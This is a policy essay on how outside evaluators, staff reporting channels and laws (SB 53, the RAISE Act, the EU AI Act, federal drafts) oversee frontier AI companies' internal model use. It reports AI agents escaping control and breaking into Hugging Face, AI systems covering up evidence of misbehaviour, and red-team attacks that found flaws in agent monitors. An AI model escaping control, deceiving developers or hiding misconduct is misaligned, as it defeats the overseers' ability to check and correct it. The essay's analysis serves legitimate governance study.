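OpenAI's pilots are narrower than Anthropic's arrangement. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found them much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but agreed that the pilots fell short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a different promise, the one companies made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

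A small team with one well-defined question may answer it better than a team told to look at everything. But OpenAI had to agree to the questions, and an assessor studying alignment tests is unlikely to discover that staff started using a model before its safety review.

Google and Meta have taken part in a more limited exercise, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Over four weeks, METR assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies. Apart from any removals the report noted, no company had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. xAI did not take part.

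### More access, less published evidence

METR's work at Anthropic shows that greater access doesn't automatically give the public more evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They saw only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

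METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared two weeks later and is the source of the estimate that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate. METR had much greater access this time and could freely share its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster.

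That is a serious reason, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could make the danger worse. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

Outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement on a hard question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued against this kind of reliance in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). In Cotra's view, outsiders should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust them to answer difficult scientific questions correctly. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can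 spot a weak or overly friendly evaluator.

Cotra also doubts that there is much to verify yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and produce new evidence. Her argument is convincing for misalignment, where nobody has a settled way to measure the risk, but less so for simple procedural promises. A reviewer doesn't need better science to find out whether a company tested a model before or after staff began using it.

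### How independent are the reviewers?

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic said both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better but said neither yet existed. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

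Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but it sells AI projects to its own clients and benefits when they trust the models. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably keep operating without Anthropic's goodwill, but it could not do this kind of assessment without Anthropic's permission.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and is too close to the company socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standards for accountants.

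Anthropic's own rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports are looser than that. They exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company, and anyone related to, living with or romantically involved with one of its employees, but they don't exclude employees' friends. The rules also apply to the reviewers' managers. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them know one another, so a ban on all social ties might exclude nearly everyone qualified. Using several reviewers from different social circles would be more practical.

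METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. METR called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate and thought the company might have crossed a warning threshold without recognising it. Gyges has a stronger argument about authority. Anthropic could end the arrangement, and the only certain consequence would be bad publicity. OpenAI could let its pilots expire, which would attract even less attention because they end within months anyway. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly what conditions and limits it worked under, so it could at least say if OpenAI had denied it access to something important.

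### Seeing internal use as it happens

Reviews of reports tend to be out of date by the time they appear. METR's November review of the August Risk Report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR published its assessment of the company's research speed the same day, but with people inside the company, it could describe conditions in October, only weeks earlier.

Six people cannot watch everything a company's agents do, so they depend on the company's logs and monitors. In March 2026, a METR employee reported finding several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of attacks on some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported similar results after three weeks at OpenAI. METR has also warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, which could mislead evaluators as easily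 as staff.

These tests are among the most useful things outsiders have done, because they examine safeguards on internal use directly. A monitor either catches the planted misbehaviour or misses it, so the tests don't require agreement about how dangerous a model is or how much risk is acceptable. If the monitor misses it, the company can fix the flaw before a real agent exploits it.

### Reports from staff

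Employees can notice things that visiting evaluators miss. Anthropic gives the final, unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, so any of them can object if the public version is misleading.

Anthropic staff can report possible breaches of the policy by name or anonymously. They can choose who receives the report, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, they can go to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter, including on complaints it could not substantiate. In a March 2026 update, Anthropic added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which may suit an employee who has a doubt but not enough evidence for a complaint.

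Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Confidentiality may still limit what they can reveal, and the promise is separate from any legal protection for whistleblowers.

The main weakness of the internal channel is that the company can keep the results private. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, but it only "may" tell the public. Embedded evaluators could partly make up for this because employees can talk to them directly, though a frightened employee might still prefer an anonymous form to a conversation in the company's offices.

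## How laws turn the frameworks into duties

California, New York and the European Union all expect frontier AI companies to write a safety framework and follow it, but let each company choose most of its own danger thresholds. A company can therefore break the law by ignoring its framework, even though lawmakers decided very little of what the framework contains.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the thinking behind California's version. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious danger. California therefore has companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose their evidence, which government bodies then check. The checking is less developed than the disclosure. Singer and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation,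 get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legal archive AGORA's copy of the text, requires each of these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework.

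The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. Two deal directly with internal use. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively internally". It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

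These duties require a company to describe its approach, but a poor approach might satisfy them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier draft "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". A company could probably comply by describing a weak review and then carrying it out.

The law is more definite about severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Fifty casualties is far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the law sets no probability threshold, so it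 doesn't specify how much risk a company may accept.

| Subject | What a large developer must do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish it, review it yearly, and justify any material change within 30 days | The public |
| New models | Summarise risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role by the time of release | The public |
| Internal use | Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
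| Critical safety incidents | Report most incidents within 15 days, but those that could soon kill or seriously injure someone within 24 hours | The same office, or another suitable authority for urgent reports |
| Staff concerns | Provide an anonymous channel and monthly updates | The company's officers and directors |

The internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the state portal where companies submit them and where the public can also report incidents. Companies may redact what they publish, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

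The law also forbids retaliation against staff who report serious dangers or violations to the Attorney General, but it protects only employees whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without such a job who noticed something alarming in an agent's logs might have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

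### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's July incident showed a gap in the law's definition of a critical safety incident. An event must generally involve death, injury or catastrophic harm to qualify. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but this must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and show materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause comes closest to covering the incident, but a prosecutor would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and not merely escaped.

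The Hugging Face incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The monitoring rule it proposed would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face incident well, but it would miss a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that get around a company's internal security.

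California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, nevertheless subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it in mid-November. His office announced the subpoena in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

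Bonta called OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance claims are much older than SB 53 and don't depend on whether a company followed its framework. A court may therefore judge OpenAI's internal testing largely under law unrelated to safety frameworks.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but thought it imposed broad duties without enough detail. Amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to the law firm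 Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the cap on penalties at $1 million per violation, the same as California's.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an ordinary incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also requires large developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. The department has broad power to write rules, so it could define vague terms in the law. California's agencies have much narrower powers under SB 53.

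The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier, the EU had published a Code of Practice that sets out how companies can meet them. Companies that sign the Code write a Safety and Security Framework with their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. The Act as adopted in 2024 let the European Commission fine model providers only from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million.

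The Code also has a broader duty to report incidents. It covers the whole life of a model, and companies must report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model that caused them. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face seems to fit this duty much better than it fits California's.

### Three gaps for internal use

Kwon and Casper examined these laws and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in January 2026. They found that models used inside a company could escape oversight because the laws' scope was unclear, because assessments happened at fixed points while models kept changing, and because regulators lacked information.

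| Law | Unclear scope | Fixed checks on changing models | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Covers "extensive" internal use but doesn't define it | Periodic summaries; the company decides which changes need new disclosures | Summaries without the test data; no register of developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same undefined term; covers only models with a link to New York | As in California | Summaries without the test data; a register of developers but not of their models |
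| EU AI Act and Code | Probably covers models at work inside a company, but nobody had tested this | New assessment after a material change, as judged by the company | A general framework; detailed model reports only for models on the market |
| The 2025 federal bill | Penalties for deployment apply only when a model leaves the company | Assessment before release, with yearly updates to Congress | Code and weights on request, if officials know whom to ask |

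The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models "placed on the market" and AI systems "put into service", including for a company's own use. Under an explanatory passage in the Act, a model should count as being on the market if the company that made it builds it into a system and puts that system to work. An internal agent with tools and permissions is such a system, so Kwon and Casper expect the Act to cover most such agents. If they are right, a company might also have to produce a detailed report on each model, but they expect regulators to receive mainly the general framework.

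Gradual change is hard to catch under any of these laws. Suppose a company makes an internal agent 2% more capable every week. After 13 weeks, roughly the time between two quarterly summaries, the agent is 29% more capable (1.02¹³ ≈ 1.29), even though the company could honestly have judged each change too small to matter.

The lack of information is a worse problem, because a regulator usually needs to know that a model exists before it can ask about it, and an internal model may leave no public trace.

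Since January, New York has finished its law and given a regulator the power to clarify "extensive" use. California's subpoena shows that a state can demand internal records, but it did so only after an incident had become public. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI see more than any regulator described here, but their access depends on agreements with the companies. Kwon and Casper describe California's internal-use summaries as quarterly, but the law lets a company choose another reasonable schedule.

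### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two frameworks. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says this document shows how its practices fit the law in California and the EU, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

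Companies have ordinary reasons to keep a legal document separate from their main framework. OpenAI's legal document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, for which its main framework has no thresholds. A company's lawyers are also likely to want a stable text with carefully defined terms, while its safety staff may want to set ambitious goals without risking a fine for missing one.

But the split may prevent the Attorney General from enforcing the most demanding promises. SB 53 penalises a company that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". If that means only the compliance document, OpenAI could break the Preparedness Framework's rule on large-scale internal deployment without breaking the law, unless the compliance document had the same rule. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute began in February, before OpenAI published its second document. A similar complaint might be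 harder to bring now.

A prosecutor could plausibly argue that the voluntary documents count as frameworks under SB 53, whatever the companies call them, because the law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A company could therefore be liable for announcing that it had followed its voluntary policy when it knew it had not. It would be much harder to pursue a company that broke a voluntary promise and kept quiet.

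A company can also take on new duties by writing a compliance document. In September, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 when it released its Astra models. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and the group said the company had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Unlike the February complaint, this one concerns a missing public document, so outsiders can check it.

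### What Congress might add

The Great American AI Act, an early federal draft from June 2026, largely copied state laws. It would require developers to publish frameworks that cover decisions about internal use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An event would not have to cause actual harm to count as an incident, so the draft might have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The draft left out California's clause on models that deceive their developers. The essay *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet* points to a more important addition, which is that outside auditors would check twice a year whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate.

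*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more serious proposals that were before Congress by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. That is a shift for the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, who presented their first version in July as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

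Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in regulating internal use. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as external deployment, which none of the three large companies' frameworks fully requires. The government could also make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and keep a set level of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people and organisations. In *Jacobs,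 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors call the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, though emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main rules would apply from July 2028. Kwon and Casper quote Sam Altman as giving March 2028, four months earlier, as OpenAI's target for a true automated AI researcher.

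The White House is moving faster but with less legal force. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes President Trump's safety framework as self-regulatory.

### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would give the government less power. The government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's reporting, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico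 Reports* (2026).

These figures closely match those in SB 53. The California law uses them to define the risks a company has to manage, whereas Anthropic's draft would use them to determine when the government could step in. Requiring the risk to be "imminent" would make intervention rare. A misaligned model that slowly corrupted its successors, for example, might be extremely dangerous without ever posing an imminent risk.

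Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each company. If they found an imminent risk of this kind, they would have 72 hours to report it. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also override some state laws. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected.

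In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a tougher plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

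The wait would delay a company by less than the full length of the wait, because the company could keep using the older model. Suppose the next model would take 180 days to build with the old model's help and 90 with the new model's, because the new model doubles the speed of research. With a 60-day wait, the company would do a third of the work in the first 60 days and the rest in another 60, finishing 30 days later than it would without the wait. In general, if the wait lasts *w* days and the new model multiplies the speed of research by *s*, the delay is *w* × (1 − 1/*s*), as long as the wait ends before the project does.

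A 90-day wait would delay research by only about 8 days if the new model sped it up by 10%, but by 45 days if the model doubled its speed and about 68 if it quadrupled it. The rule would therefore cause the longest delays for the models that could most accelerate AI development, and evaluators would have the full 60 or 90 days to look for signs of sabotage.

Lawmakers would still have to define "much stronger" and what counts as helping. A model that grades its successor's answers is helping to build it, as is one that writes training code. Regulators would also need to know when the wait began and whether staff had respected it, so they would depend on company logs or evaluators who could read them.

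### Capture, and the incentive to promise less

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", accusing Anthropic of seeking rules that would benefit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The accusation has some merit, because large companies can bear the cost of regulation more easily. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million but only 0.1% for one earning $20 billion. However, lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California largely does. A waiting period would also cause the longest delays for the company with the best model for AI research, which could well be Anthropic.

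The charge of self-interest fits the leaked draft better, but here the objection is that the draft is too weak. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

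The laws already in force face a different objection. If the state punishes a company for breaking its own promises but sets almost no minimum for what it must promise, the company's safest course is to promise little. A company that promises to test every model before staff use it, and then misses one test out of 20, could be fined, while a less careful company that promised only to "consider" such tests would not be.

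It is hard to tell how strong this incentive is in practice. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause five months after California passed SB 53, but it gave other reasons, and it had already put its legal commitments in a separate document. Such separate documents are better evidence of the incentive, since they let a company keep ambitious promises out of the text it expects regulators to enforce. A $1 million fine is unlikely to worry a large developer, but a court ruling that it broke its safety rules might, especially if other people were suing it.

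A legal minimum would remove much of the incentive to write a vague framework. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set the standards, so a company could not reduce its duties simply by using vaguer wording. Officials would then have to decide how much risk was acceptable, a question California avoided by referring only to "foreseeable and material" risks.
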